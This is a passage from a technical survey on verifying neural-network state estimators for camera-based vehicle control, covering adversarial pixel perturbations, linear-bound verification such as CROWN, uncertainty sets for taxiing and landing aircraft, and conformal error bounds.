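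$$\Delta y \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\Delta y - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\Delta y} \big\| L_\theta(y + \Delta y) - x^* \big\|^2 \Big).$$

A second clip keeps every pixel between black and white. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.005, a pixel reaches the limit of its budget in four steps. Attacks usually run for longer because a derivative can change sign, and the pixel's value must then move in the opposite direction. In a simulation by Rober and colleagues, this kind of attack, with a budget of 0.021, took the aircraft off the runway when no safety filter was active.

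An attacker who wants to cause a crash chooses the false state based on how the controller will respond to it. To measure sensitivity, the false state should instead be well beyond where the attack can push the estimate. Otherwise the attack stops when it reaches the false state, and the measured sensitivity is too low. There should be separate runs for left and right and for each direction of heading.

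The search can also stop too early if it starts where the function is flat. The function $10\max(0,\, y - 0.51)$ from the previous section is flat at $y = 0.5$, so an attack that starts there never moves and misses the error of 0.1 that a budget of 0.02 allows. Random starting points help, because a quarter of the range from 0.48 to 0.52 lies above 0.51, where the derivative is 10. The chance that ten random starts all miss is about 6%. With thousands of pixels, useful starting points may be a far smaller share of the perturbations the budget allows, and no number of failed attempts proves that there are none.

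### Enclosing the network between lines

Verification has to cover every pattern at once. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value from the bounds in the previous layer. It is fast, but it ignores that many neurons depend on the same pixels.

Linear-bound verification keeps that dependence. CROWN, the method Rober and colleagues use, encloses each rectified linear unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input $a$ can lie anywhere between a negative value $l$ and a positive value $u$, then

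$$\alpha a \;\le\; \max(0, a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph. The lower line passes through the bend and can have any slope from 0 to 1. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation.

The calculation then runs backwards from the output. To bound the estimate from above, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, where the same replacement applies, and so on down to the pixels. The result is one linear function with weights $w_j$ and constant $b$ that lies above the estimate for every image within the budget. Its largest value is

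$$\sum_j w_j y_j + b + \epsilon \sum_j |w_j| .$$

The last term resembles the first-order estimate of an attack's effect, but this bound is guaranteed because the lines enclose the network's output for every perturbation within the budget, not just at one point. Applying the same calculation to the earlier layers gives $l$ and $u$.

For the one-pixel network at $z = 0.5$, the unit's input runs from −0.05 to 0.05. The upper line gives $\hat{x} \le 3z - 0.9$, which equals the exact maximum of 0.75 at the brightest allowed pixel. A flat lower line gives $\hat{x} \ge z$, which equals the exact minimum of 0.45 at the darkest. A lower line of slope 1 gives $\hat{x} \ge 5z - 2$, which is 0.25 at the darkest pixel, so the bound on the width is 0.5 instead of the 0.3 that the flat line gives. Successors of CROWN therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

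Two neurons that cancel show what each method loses. Let

$$\hat{x} = 10\max(0,\, z - 0.5) - 9\max(0,\, z - 0.5),$$

which is simply $\max(0,\, z - 0.5)$. The budget is still 0.05, and the entries are widths of the output range.

| | $z = 0.8$ | $z = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| True width | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Intervals | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Lines, flat lower line where a unit can switch | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Lines, best slopes | 0.1 | 0.475 |
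| Lines, after splitting at $z = 0.5$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |

At $z = 0.8$, the interval method combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, although the same pixel feeds both. The lines bound each neuron as a function of the pixel, so the two terms cancel correctly. At $z = 0.5$, both neurons can switch on or off within the budget, and even the best lines give a bound nearly ten times too wide. Splitting solves this by treating pixel values below and above 0.5 as separate cases, because the network is linear in each. A *complete* verifier keeps splitting until it has a definite answer, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that can switch.

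### What a large gap means

If the attack moves the estimate by 0.3 m and the verified bound is 3 m, either the attack is weak or the bound is loose. More work on both usually shows which. The attack was weak if more random starts and steps raise the lower value, and the bound was loose if better slopes or a few splits reduce the upper value. Only units that can switch within the budget loosen the linear bounds, so if there are few of them and the gap is still large, the attack is the first thing to suspect.

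Shrinking the budget gives a cleaner test. For almost any image, no unit can switch if the budget is small enough. The network is then linear over the whole budget, so the verified bound is exact and a single attack step of size ε finds the worst pattern. Any remaining gap between the attack result and the verified bound points to a mistake, such as the attack and the verifier processing the image differently. An attack result above the verified bound points to a mistake at any budget.

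On a small network, a complete verifier can determine the sensitivity through a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the estimate can ever move by more than 1 m. If the sensitivity is between 0 and 8 m, ten checks that each halve the range narrow it down to less than a centimetre.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, trained networks to control simulated systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, from images of 25 by 25 to 100 by 100 pixels. They then compared verified bounds on future states with states sampled from simulation. The gap between the two grew with the time horizon and tended to be wider for larger images, but they could not explain it. Larger images may make future states harder to bound. However, each image size had its own controller, and those trained on the largest images may have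 behaved more erratically. Tightening the bounds for one fixed controller would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

A safety argument has to use the upper map until the gap between the maps closes. The lower map is useful for rejecting designs, since an attack that moves the estimate by 5 m rules out any margin that allows for less. Rober and colleagues publish only a verified map, and it is for range measurements, not images, so the size of the gap for a camera-based estimator is unknown.

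### Budgets that tie the pixels together

So far every pixel has varied independently. A change in lighting is far more restricted, because one number fixes the change in all the pixels. A brightness budget adds the same value $b$ to each pixel, with $|b| \le \beta$. A contrast budget multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed mean μ by a factor $c$ close to 1:

$$\tilde{y}_j = y_j + b, \qquad \tilde{y}_j = \mu + c\,(y_j - \mu).$$

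A uniform brightness change of up to 0.02 is also allowed under a per-pixel budget of 0.02, so it can never do more harm than the worst per-pixel change. It often does much less, because to first order its effect is β times the absolute value of the sum of the derivatives, and derivatives of opposite sign cancel. If 64 inputs have a derivative of 0.5 m per unit of brightness and another 64 have −0.5, independent changes of 0.02 can move the estimate by up to 1.28 m, while a uniform change doesn't move it.

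Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, compared these budgets on a prototype Airbus network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. They used Marabou, a complete verifier, on the images the network classified correctly. Ordinary verifiers can handle brightness and contrast if the network gets an extra first layer that computes the pixels from $b$ or $c$.

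| Perturbation | Images proved safe |
|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 of 1,145 (73%) |
| Independent pixels, up to 0.05 | 235 of 1,097 (21%) |
| Independent pixels, up to 0.1 | 14 of 1,097 (1%) |

For independent changes of 0.05, the verifier found a misclassification in another 325 images and left 537 undecided. The true share of safe images could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

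Anyone who maps several budgets can skip some verifier runs, because a proof for one budget also holds for all smaller ones, and a counterexample also holds for all larger ones. By working through the budgets in a suitable order, Elboher and colleagues deduced 59% of the noise and brightness results without running the verifier.

A per-pixel budget describes camera movement poorly. If a runway edge with a contrast of 0.5 shifts by one pixel, some pixels change by 0.5, and a budget that large also allows images in which the edge has disappeared. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, bound the effect of camera movement directly. A homography maps each pixel in a new view of a flat surface to the matching point in the original image, where interpolation between neighbouring pixels gives the brightness. As the camera turns,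 the pixel's brightness traces a curve, which may go from black to white and back to grey.

Durand and colleagues fit line segments above and below the curve using sampled angles. They then shift the segments outwards until a bound on the curve's slope guarantees that the curve also stays between them at the angles that were not sampled. VENUS, a complete verifier, takes these segments as input. The method assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view.

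They tested the method on 100 images from each of three standard benchmarks. For handwritten digits, they certified 76% of the images against yaw (a sideways turn of the camera) of up to 1°, 25% against up to 5° and none against up to 10°. For small photographs of objects, they certified 7% against up to 5°. They certified no traffic signs against any of the camera movements, although 178 of those runs timed out. These shares are lower limits because the method lets each pixel vary separately between its upper and lower linear bounds, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera could take.

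A movement budget also means something different for a state estimator than for a classifier. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, a classifier's output should stay the same, but an estimate of lateral offset should change by half a metre. For the taxiing aircraft, the useful movement budgets cover changes in camera pose that the network doesn't estimate, such as pitching when the aircraft brakes or a slightly crooked mounting.

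### Runways seen from the air

In *Verification for Object Detection*, an early attempt to verify runway detection, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) trained a network to draw a box around the runway in colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. They counted an image as stable if, under every allowed perturbation, the predicted and true boxes overlapped on at least half the total area they covered. They used 40 synthetic images of one airport, taken about 0.6 to 2 km from the runway.

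At a per-pixel budget of 0.0004, CROWN certified 97.2% of the boxes. A mixture of intervals and lines, which takes less computation, certified 8.3%, and intervals alone certified none. The step after the network mattered almost as much. When Cohen and colleagues replaced their exact bounds on the overlap with ordinary interval arithmetic, CROWN's share fell to 25%. A designer who converts a network's output into a position therefore has to bound that conversion as carefully as the network itself.

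A budget of 0.0004 is only about a tenth of one brightness step. At 0.0008, CROWN certified only 27.8% of the boxes. Cohen and colleagues report no attack for comparison, so the drop may come from the network's sensitivity or from loose bounds. Along one simulated approach in their study, a brightness change of 0.002 caused the most instability when the aircraft was far from the runway.

The 2026 studies moved on to camera movement. Durand and colleagues tested a network that only has to decide whether a runway is visible and had not been trained for robustness. They certified its answer for 16% of the test images against camera shifts of 10 cm and for 1% against rotations of 1°.

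*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) examines a complete pose estimator, in which the YOLOv8-Pose detector finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images to imitate a banking aircraft, and in some tests they also changed the contrast. They counted a position error of more than 1,000 m as a failure.

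They compared a version of projected gradient descent with random search and with GeoRobust, a tool that divides the range of angles and contrasts into rectangles, tests a point in each, and subdivides those that could still contain the worst case. When both rotation (up to 10°) and contrast varied, the gradient attack stalled at a median error of about 500 m, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 m within two seconds. The gradient attack did no better than random search on rotations alone, and worse once contrast varied too. Failing to beat random search is the clearest sign that an attack has stopped at a poor local optimum. With only one or two parameters, it is practical to test closely spaced values across the whole range instead. Rotations from −15° to 15° in steps of 0.1° need 301 runs of the network per image.

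Distance had the opposite effect here. Below about 2,600 m, a roll budget of about 15° was enough to make nine out of ten images fail, compared with about 30° at longer range. These angles are therefore far from safe tolerances. A missed runway counted as an error of 5,000 m, so some images may have failed because the rotation moved a runway corner out of a close-up image and the runway was not detected.

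The two distance effects don't contradict each other. Cohen and colleagues changed the brightness and worked entirely within 2 km, while Theau and Ducoffe rotated the image and compared near approaches with far ones. A sensitivity map applies to one kind of perturbation, so an estimate that is robust to one kind at a given state may be sensitive to another kind there.

GeoRobust's results also come from a search and are not verified bounds. Theau and Ducoffe report that the search narrowed the area of interest by more than 80% within ten iterations, and they describe angles at which it found no failure as a zone of guaranteed robustness. But the search has no known limit on how steeply the error can change, so it could set aside a rectangle that contains a narrow peak. Its convergence also requires the detector to keep selecting the same runway candidate, and a lost detection breaks this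 condition.

### How large a network can be

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the annual contest in which the organizers run every tool on the same hardware to compare speed and scalability. Durand and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, has dominated recent editions. The size of network such tools can handle depends on the budget and on how tight the bound has to be.

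The runway object classifier of Elboher and colleagues has 1,024 inputs and about 8,000 rectified linear units. Proving one image safe against independent changes of 0.05 took five minutes on average, and many queries hit the time limit of more than six hours. The detector of Cohen and colleagues has 196,608 inputs and, by its layer sizes, roughly 918,000 units. Linear bounds worked on it only for perturbations smaller than one brightness step. CROWN's running time grows polynomially with the number of layers and the number of units per layer, so on large networks the bounds usually become useless before the computation becomes impossible.

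For image-based control, Estornell and colleagues used a six-layer network with up to 30,000 input values. At that size, bounding the image alone took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step, depending on the task. That is fast enough for a map made in advance but far too slow for a vehicle that takes ten images a second. YOLOv8-Pose has so far been tested only by search, and Theau and Ducoffe leave its formal verification to future work.

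### Narrow peaks and missing light

A grid can miss a peak in sensitivity. If the network's output changes abruptly around one image, the peak covers every state whose image differs from that one by at most ε per pixel, because an attacker can turn any of those images into it. If the most affected pixel changes by 0.2 per metre of movement and ε is 0.02, the peak extends about 0.1 m to either side, and a grid with points every 0.5 m can miss it. In a sharp image, where a pixel may change by 2 per metre, the peak may extend only a centimetre. Testing random states between the grid points checks for missed peaks with little extra computation. If the sensitivity at these states is often well above that at neighbouring grid points, the grid is too coarse.

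Verification can cover the space between grid points if it uses a larger budget. Suppose every image in a grid cell differs from the image at the grid point by at most δ per pixel. An output range computed at the grid point with a budget of ε + δ then contains the range for every image in the cell with a budget of ε. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the budget rises to 0.07 and the bounds become much looser. A finer grid lowers δ but requires more images. The value of δ is usually only an estimate from sampled images, though for a flat scene the pixel bounds of Durand and colleagues could supply a guaranteed value.

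The other common gap is lighting. A map made from one image per state measures sensitivity only under the lighting in those images. In the runway-edge example, haze made the same perturbation ten times as harmful. Elboher and colleagues' classifier showed a similar dependence. They proved 235 images safe with independent pixel changes of 0.05, but only 52 when the brightness could also shift by up to 0.5. If sensitivity varies as much between images taken at one state as it does between neighbouring states, the map mainly reflects the weather when the images were taken. The remedy is to use more images per state, or a separate map for each lighting condition the vehicle can recognize.

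## Bounding the true state from an attacked image

An engineer makes a sensitivity map from known states and clean images, but a moving vehicle must work out where it could be from one received image, which an attacker may have changed. The *uncertainty set* is the set of true states consistent with that image, the perturbation budget and the bound on the nominal error. Rober and colleagues compute a new box enclosing this set for every image.

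### From the image to a box

Let $\tilde y$ be the received image, $y$ the unknown clean image and $x$ the true state.

1. The attacker changed no pixel by more than ε. The clean image therefore differs from the received one by at most ε in every pixel, and it lies somewhere in the set $\{y' : \|y' - \tilde y\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$.
2. Neural network verification computes a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ on component $i$ of the estimate, valid for every image in this set. The clean image is one of them, so $l_i \le L_i(y) \le u_i$.
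3. On the clean image, the estimator is wrong by at most the nominal error bound $e_i$, so $|L_i(y) - x_i| \le e_i$.

Together these give

$$l_i - e_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; u_i + e_i ,$$

and the intervals for all the components form the box. Rober and colleagues state that the box contains the true state but don't print the argument, which needs no more than these three lines. The nominal error bound comes from clean images, so it applies to $L(y)$, the estimate the vehicle would have made without an attack. The vehicle never learns this estimate, but it only needs to know the range.

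The one-pixel network $\hat x = z + 4\max(0, z - 0.5)$ from the previous section illustrates the result. Let ε be 0.05, the nominal error bound 0.1 and the clean pixel 0.48. The clean estimate is then also 0.48, so the true state is between 0.38 and 0.58.

| Received pixel | Possible clean pixels | Range of the estimate | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
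| 0.48 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.65 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 1.00 |

Every box contains the whole interval from 0.38 to 0.58. By choosing the received pixel, the attacker can make the box twice as wide, but cannot make it exclude the true state without exceeding the budget. The received image is within ε of the clean one, and the candidates in step 1 are within ε of the received one, so they can differ from the clean image by up to 2ε. To know in advance how large the box can become at a given state, a designer should therefore map the verified range for a budget of 2ε.

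Verification works on the received image itself, so the vehicle needs no stored map while it is moving. The steeper the network is around that image, the wider the range between $l_i$ and $u_i$. In the one-dimensional example of Rober and colleagues, where the estimator is exact and ε is 0.1, the box is about 0.79 wide for a measurement corresponding to $x = -0.95$ and about 0.04 wide for one corresponding to $x = 0.95$.

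Their maps of box volume are for range measurements. For images, they show only one taxiing run, in which the box extended past the runway's edge between 233 and 236 m along the runway. They attribute such jumps in size to varying sensitivity. They also simulated 100,000 trajectories for that run, but after each step they moved every simulated state back into the current box. The trajectories therefore test how the safety filter uses the box but can't show whether the box contains the true state.

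A box also does not capture relationships between the coordinates. Suppose every pattern that raises the offset estimate by 1 m also raises the heading estimate by 2°, and the offset range is 0 to 2 m. The box then includes an offset of 2 m with a heading of 0°, which no pattern can produce. Linear-bound verification can bound any weighted sum of the outputs, so also bounding twice the offset minus the heading would exclude such combinations. The nominal error bound for that sum is twice the offset's bound plus the heading's.

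### When the nominal error bound fails

The verified range comes with a proof, but the nominal error bound is based only on calibration. Rober and colleagues use the same bound for every state, with one number per coordinate.

If the bound fails, the box can miss the true state, and the computation doesn't detect this. For example, if the bound is 0.5 m and fog raises the actual error to 2 m, the true position can be up to 1.5 m outside the box. A wide verified range may still cover the true position, but a narrow one leaves no room for the extra error, so the failure does the most harm where the estimator looks most robust. A network that no longer responds to the runway in fog has a tiny verified range, so its box is small and misses the true state. The size of the box therefore doesn't show whether the network has seen such conditions before.

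A single error bound for all states is also too loose where the error is small. If the error reaches 1.5 m only near the edges of the runway and stays below 0.3 m elsewhere, a bound of 1.5 m makes every box in the middle 2.4 m wider than a bound of 0.3 m would.

A bound that depends on the state would fix this, but using one appears circular, since the state is what the vehicle is trying to find. The way out is to test each candidate state with the bound that applies at that candidate:

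$$\mathcal X = \{\, x : \; l_i - e_i(x) \le x_i \le u_i + e_i(x) \ \text{for every } i \,\}.$$

The set contains the true state because the bound $e_i(x)$ holds there. With a table of regions, the computation takes one interval per region, intersects it with that region and takes the union of the results.

For example, suppose the bound is 0.3 m for offsets up to 6 m from the centreline and 1.5 m beyond that, and verification returns a range of 4 to 5 m. If the aircraft is within 6 m of the centreline, its offset is between 3.7 and 5.3 m. If it is farther out, the larger bound gives 2.5 to 6.5 m, but only the part beyond 6 m applies. The aircraft is therefore either between 3.7 and 5.3 m or between 6 and 6.5 m from the centreline.

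The error bound depends on the true state, so looking it up at the estimate can exclude the aircraft's true position. For example, an estimate of 4.5 m lies in the inner region, where the bound gives a range of 3.7 to 5.3 m. That range would miss an aircraft that is really at 6.4 m. A uniform bound large enough to be safe would include that position, but would give a wider range of 2.5 to 6.5 m.

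A designer can instead group the calibration errors by the clean estimate. The vehicle must then use the largest bound for any estimate between $l_i$ and $u_i$, because any of them could be the clean estimate. Similarly, a separate bound for fog helps only if an attacker cannot make the vehicle mistake fog for clear air. Otherwise, the larger bound must apply in both conditions.

### Ruling out poses by geometry

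The values of $e_i(x)$ can be statistical bounds from recorded data, which the next section covers, or they can come from a marking whose exact shape is known, such as a runway number or a road sign. The marking's shape and the camera's focal length and resolution determine which image each pose produces, so the vehicle can rule out every pose that could not have produced the image it received.

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) bounds the state of a landing aircraft from an attacked black-and-white camera image. The method divides the possible positions of the runway's corners in the image into small regions. For each region, reachability analysis finds all the pixels that the runway's edges could occupy. A mask removes every other pixel from the received image, and a second filter checks whether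 what remains is a line that the region could have produced. The region that passes both tests bounds the aircraft's state. An ordinary neural network also estimates the state. The system keeps this estimate if it falls within the bound and otherwise uses the region's centre.

The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the picture looks like a runway and no other object lights up pixels that the runway could occupy in the correct region. The test used a model runway 20 cm wide, with the camera 1.6 to 1.8 m away and 0.8 to 1 m up. Santa Cruz and Shoukry collected 1,320 images and give the state error for two of them, 0.078 and 0.045. Each state varied by only 0.2, so always guessing the midpoint would have given an error of at most 0.1 in each. The test therefore shows little about the filter's accuracy, though it does show that the filter can pick the runway out of a cluttered picture.

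Ladner and colleagues extend the idea to all six components of the pose, three for position and three for orientation. Before the flight, they divide the range of poses into thousands of boxes and compute an outer bound on the pixels the marking could cover when seen from the poses in each box. During the flight, the system discards every box that is inconsistent with the received image.

The method then shrinks the remaining boxes. Each corner of the marking must lie in a lit pixel, and because the method tracks how each corner moves with the pose, this limit on the corner also limits the pose. All the corners depend on the same pose, so the true pose must satisfy all of their limits at once. The result keeps the links between position and angle, which a box around separate estimates does not.

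The tests used 100 random poses in a simulated landing, for three sets of runway markings. The volumes are averages, given as shares of the whole range of poses.

| Marking | Boxes | Left after discarding | Left after shrinking | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits "30" | 5,979 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Letter R | 3,966 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 2.1 s |

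The set contained the true pose every time, and also in all 138 real images of a road sign. For the real images, its average volume was 5.5% with raw images and 1.2% after simple noise removal. Ladner and colleagues set the noise budget for these images at 1% of the pixels, based on observed noise, so a noisier scene could exceed it.

A set that fills 0.16% of a six-dimensional volume and is narrowed equally in every direction still spans about 34% of each range, because $0.34^6$ is about 0.0016. The simulated distances ran from 50 to 350 m, so 34% would be roughly 100 m. The real sets may be much narrower in distance and wider in some angle, and a designer would need to know the set's width in each coordinate to tell.

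The set of possible states grows with distance, as the earlier camera formula implies. If distance is the only unknown and the runway's width in the image is known to within one pixel either way, the possible distances span twice the one-pixel error, or about 2 m at 100 m and 18 m at 300 m. The sets that Ladner and colleagues plot show the same trend, but they don't tabulate the sizes. Santa Cruz and Shoukry express their guarantee as a single worst-case factor for the whole range, and the most distant states will tend to determine that factor.

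### Geometry as a bound on a trained network

Known geometry can also supply the missing bound for a neural state estimator. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, write the camera and marking as a renderer with fixed weights, which produces the ideal black-and-white image for any pose. They train an estimator on these images and test it on a grid of poses. The largest error on the grid is $E$, and every pose is within η of a grid pose. To cover the poses in between, they use limits on how fast the image can change with the pose ($L_r$) and how fast the estimate can change with the image ($L_n$). Their bound for the whole region is

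$$(\delta + \eta)(L_r L_n + 1) + L_n\sqrt{n} + E .$$

Here δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image, and $n$ is the number of pixels that noise may flip. The noise term grows with the square root of $n$, so quadrupling $n$ only doubles it.

The proof has a gap because it requires a finite $L_r$, but each pixel in a black-and-white image is either 0 or 1, so at some pose an arbitrarily small movement flips a pixel. If $L_r$ were finite, all the poses in a connected region would produce the same image. Counting the pixels that change repairs the argument. If the images from any pose and its nearest grid pose differ in at most $k$ pixels, their estimates differ by at most $L_n\sqrt k$, and the error without noise is at most $E + \eta + L_n\sqrt k$. Noise adds $L_n\sqrt n$ to this bound, as before. Reachability analysis of each grid cell could give $k$.

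With that repair, the method gives a nominal error bound that also holds for poses nobody tested. It is a uniform bound, but a designer can compute it separately for several ranges of distance and use the results as $e_i(x)$. Santa Cruz and colleagues report that the trained estimator kept to its certified bound on event-camera images of a road sign. (An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel.)

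However, the renderer has to match the real camera, because any mismatch counts against the noise budget. In their comparison at 640 by 480 pixels, corners in the rendered and real images were up to about 3 pixels apart. A single 200-pixel edge displaced by 3 pixels makes 600 pixels wrong. They also averaged ten frames over one second to get a clean image, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s moves 5 m in that time.

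The noise budgets in the geometric methods allow a limited number of pixels to change completely, while ε lets every pixel change slightly. For an image made by thresholding grey values, one can translate between the two. A pixel whose received value is more than ε from the threshold must have been on the same side before the attack, and all the others are uncertain. Most uncertain pixels lie along the edges of the marking, where brightness crosses the threshold. Ladner and colleagues assume that noise never switches off an edge pixel, which they justify by the reliability of event cameras at edges. An attacker with a budget of ε per pixel could violate this assumption on an ordinary camera.

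### Using earlier images

If a vehicle's position was known to within 2 m a tenth of a second ago, the vehicle can't be 10 m from that estimate now. Combining this bound with the current image takes two operations per step.

1. *Predict.* Compute every state the vehicle could have reached from the last set, given the command it executed and all allowed disturbances.
2. *Intersect.* Keep only the predicted states that also lie in the set from the new image.

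If the last set contained the true state at that step, the predicted set contains the current true state. The new image's set also contains it, so the intersection of the two sets does too. Suppose the last interval was 2 m wide and can grow by 0.2 m per step. The predicted interval is then 2.2 m wide, and the intersection is no wider, even if the new image alone allows 10 m. An attacker would have to keep the images that uninformative for 40 steps, or four seconds, before the interval reached 10 m.

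How fast the set grows depends mainly on how precisely the vehicle's motion is known. Suppose that in the taxiing model the offset is known to within 1 m either way and the heading is known to be within 5° of the runway direction. After two seconds without a useful image, the offset interval grows from 2 m to about 4 m. If the heading were known exactly at the start, the interval would grow to only about 2.3 m. A compass or gyroscope that the attacker can't reach may therefore narrow the offset interval more than a better camera would.

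Rober and colleagues use only the set from the current measurement. Intersecting it with the predicted set would limit jumps in size like the one near 233 m.

Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023) use prediction and intersection in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*. They treat linear systems and describe the sets as constrained zonotopes,

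$$\{\, c + G\beta : \; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1, \; A\beta = b \,\},$$

which are projections of a cube that linear equations may have cut. Prediction and intersection are exact for such sets, but each step adds columns to $G$ and rows to $A$, so a real-time system has to simplify the description now and then by enclosing the set in a slightly larger one. A nonlinear vehicle model needs an enclosure at every prediction. The box from neural network verification can take the place of their measurement set, because the intersection only requires that it contain the true state.

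If the set computed from one image misses the true state, a vehicle that uses only the current image is wrong for one step. If the vehicle instead intersects each new set with the earlier ones, it loses the true state permanently, because later intersections cannot add it back. At ten images a second, a nominal error bound that fails independently on one image in a thousand will first fail after 100 seconds on average.

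The intersection may eventually become empty. This proves that some assumption has failed, but not which one, and the vehicle may already have relied on a wrong set for some time. One remedy is to start from the set given by an older image and use only the images since then, so that a bad image eventually drops out. Another is to keep every state allowed by all but a few of the recent images. If three images, after correction for the vehicle's movement, allow positions of 0 to 2 m, 1 to 3 m and 7 to 9 m, no position satisfies all three. Allowing for one bad image leaves 1 to 2 m.

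### Attacks outside the budget

All the sets computed from the estimator's verified range depend on ε. If the attacker changes pixels by 0.03 and the budget ε is 0.02, the clean image may lie outside the set in step 1, so the box is no longer guaranteed to contain the true state. This can't be detected from the received image alone, because checking the budget requires the clean image. A larger ε protects against stronger attacks but widens every box.

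An object that covers part of the view can change the input by more than any reasonable ε. The small taxiing network is especially vulnerable to bright spots because only the 16 brightest pixels in each box affect its input. A white spot of 4 by 4 pixels within one box, or 0.05% of the resized picture, turns the input for that box white. On asphalt with a brightness of 0.4, this changes the input by about 0.6, which is thirty times an ε of 0.02.

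Verification can handle a patch of known size by letting the covered inputs take any value from black to white. If the patch's position is unknown, verification has to be repeated for every possible position and the results combined. A patch of 2 by 2 inputs can occupy 105 positions in the 8 by 16 image. At about 0.03 s per position, that takes over three seconds per image. If the patch hides the centreline, the combined set may also be too wide to use.

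The problem remains even when the geometry is known. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that a large object in front of the marking or an image-wide change in lighting exceeds their pixel budget. A false runway marking violates the first condition of the earlier landing filter, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tamper with the marking itself.

An attacker who replaces the whole image leaves the vehicle with no information about its state. If the substitute is a genuine picture of another part of the runway, it produces a small, consistent box around the wrong place. Comparing the box with the prediction reveals a sudden jump, but no test using a single camera can detect a sequence of substituted images that agrees with the expected motion.

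Niazi and colleagues deal with this case by adding sensors. Their attacker may add errors of any size and choose different sensors at each step, but must leave some sensors untouched. The method forms every group of sensors of a fixed size, intersects the sets within each group, and takes the union over all groups. At least one group contains only untouched sensors, so its intersection, and therefore the union, contains the true state. Any such group must provide enough information to reconstruct the whole state over time.

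Very large false readings contradict the prediction and do not affect the estimated set. To remain undetected, an attacker has to keep false readings close to what the prediction allows, which limits the damage.

Taking the union enlarges the set of possible states and adds computation. If a camera places the vehicle between 2 and 4 m, a satellite receiver places it between 7 and 8 m, and either may be under attack, the estimate has to include both intervals. Ten sensors in groups of four require 210 intersections per step. With one camera and no other sensor, the method cannot tolerate any attack of this kind, and the guarantee depends entirely on the perturbation budget.

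## Bounding the error by region from recorded data

Without an exact model of the scene, the bound on the nominal error must come from recorded drives in which a more accurate instrument measured the true state. *Conformal prediction* uses these records to compute a bound that holds with a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Computing the bound separately for each region gives the state-dependent bound $e_i(x)$ that the previous section used to narrow the set of possible states. However, the probability applies only to drives like the recorded ones, and an attacker can deliberately create different conditions.

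### A quantile of past errors

Suppose an engineer has $N$ recorded errors and expects one more. The new error is *exchangeable* with the old ones if every ordering of the $N+1$ values is equally likely. It then has the same chance of taking any place in the ranking, and the probability that it does not exceed the $k$-th smallest recorded error is at least $k/(N+1)$. To keep the chance of a larger error at or below α, the engineer uses the recorded error with rank

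$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 99 errors and α = 0.05, $k$ is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest error. With 19 errors, the bound is the largest error. With 18 errors, $k$ is 19, which exceeds the number of errors, so the bound is infinite.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. One set of 99 errors may by chance contain too few large ones. The true coverage of a bound computed from 99 errors is typically between about 93% and 97%, and with 1,500 errors it is usually within about half a percentage point of 95%.

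Images from one drive share the same light, road surface and camera mounting, so they are not exchangeable with images from another drive. Ten thousand frames from one sunny morning are little help in estimating the error on an afternoon with long shadows. The usual remedy is to treat a whole drive as one observation and record only its largest error. The bound then covers every step of a new drive simultaneously, provided the new drive is no longer than the recorded ones.

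### One bound for each region

Waite, Geng and colleagues apply this to a vehicle with known dynamics and a known controller in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025). They treat the network's output as the true value plus an error of unknown distribution, and bound the error in three steps.

1. Divide the state space into $M$ regions.
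2. For each recorded trajectory and each region, find the largest error that occurred while the true state was in that region.
3. In each region, take the conformal quantile of these values at level $1 - \alpha/M$.

In any one region, a new trajectory exceeds the bound with probability at most $\alpha/M$. The probability that it does so in at least one of the $M$ regions is at most the sum, which is α. This argument, called the union bound, works however the errors in different regions depend on each other, but it makes every additional region expensive. A finite bound requires $N + 1 \ge M/\alpha$. For α = 0.05:

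| Regions | Coverage needed in each | Fewest trajectories for a finite bound | Bound from 1,500 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 | 75th-largest error |
| 2 | 97.5% | 39 | 37th-largest |
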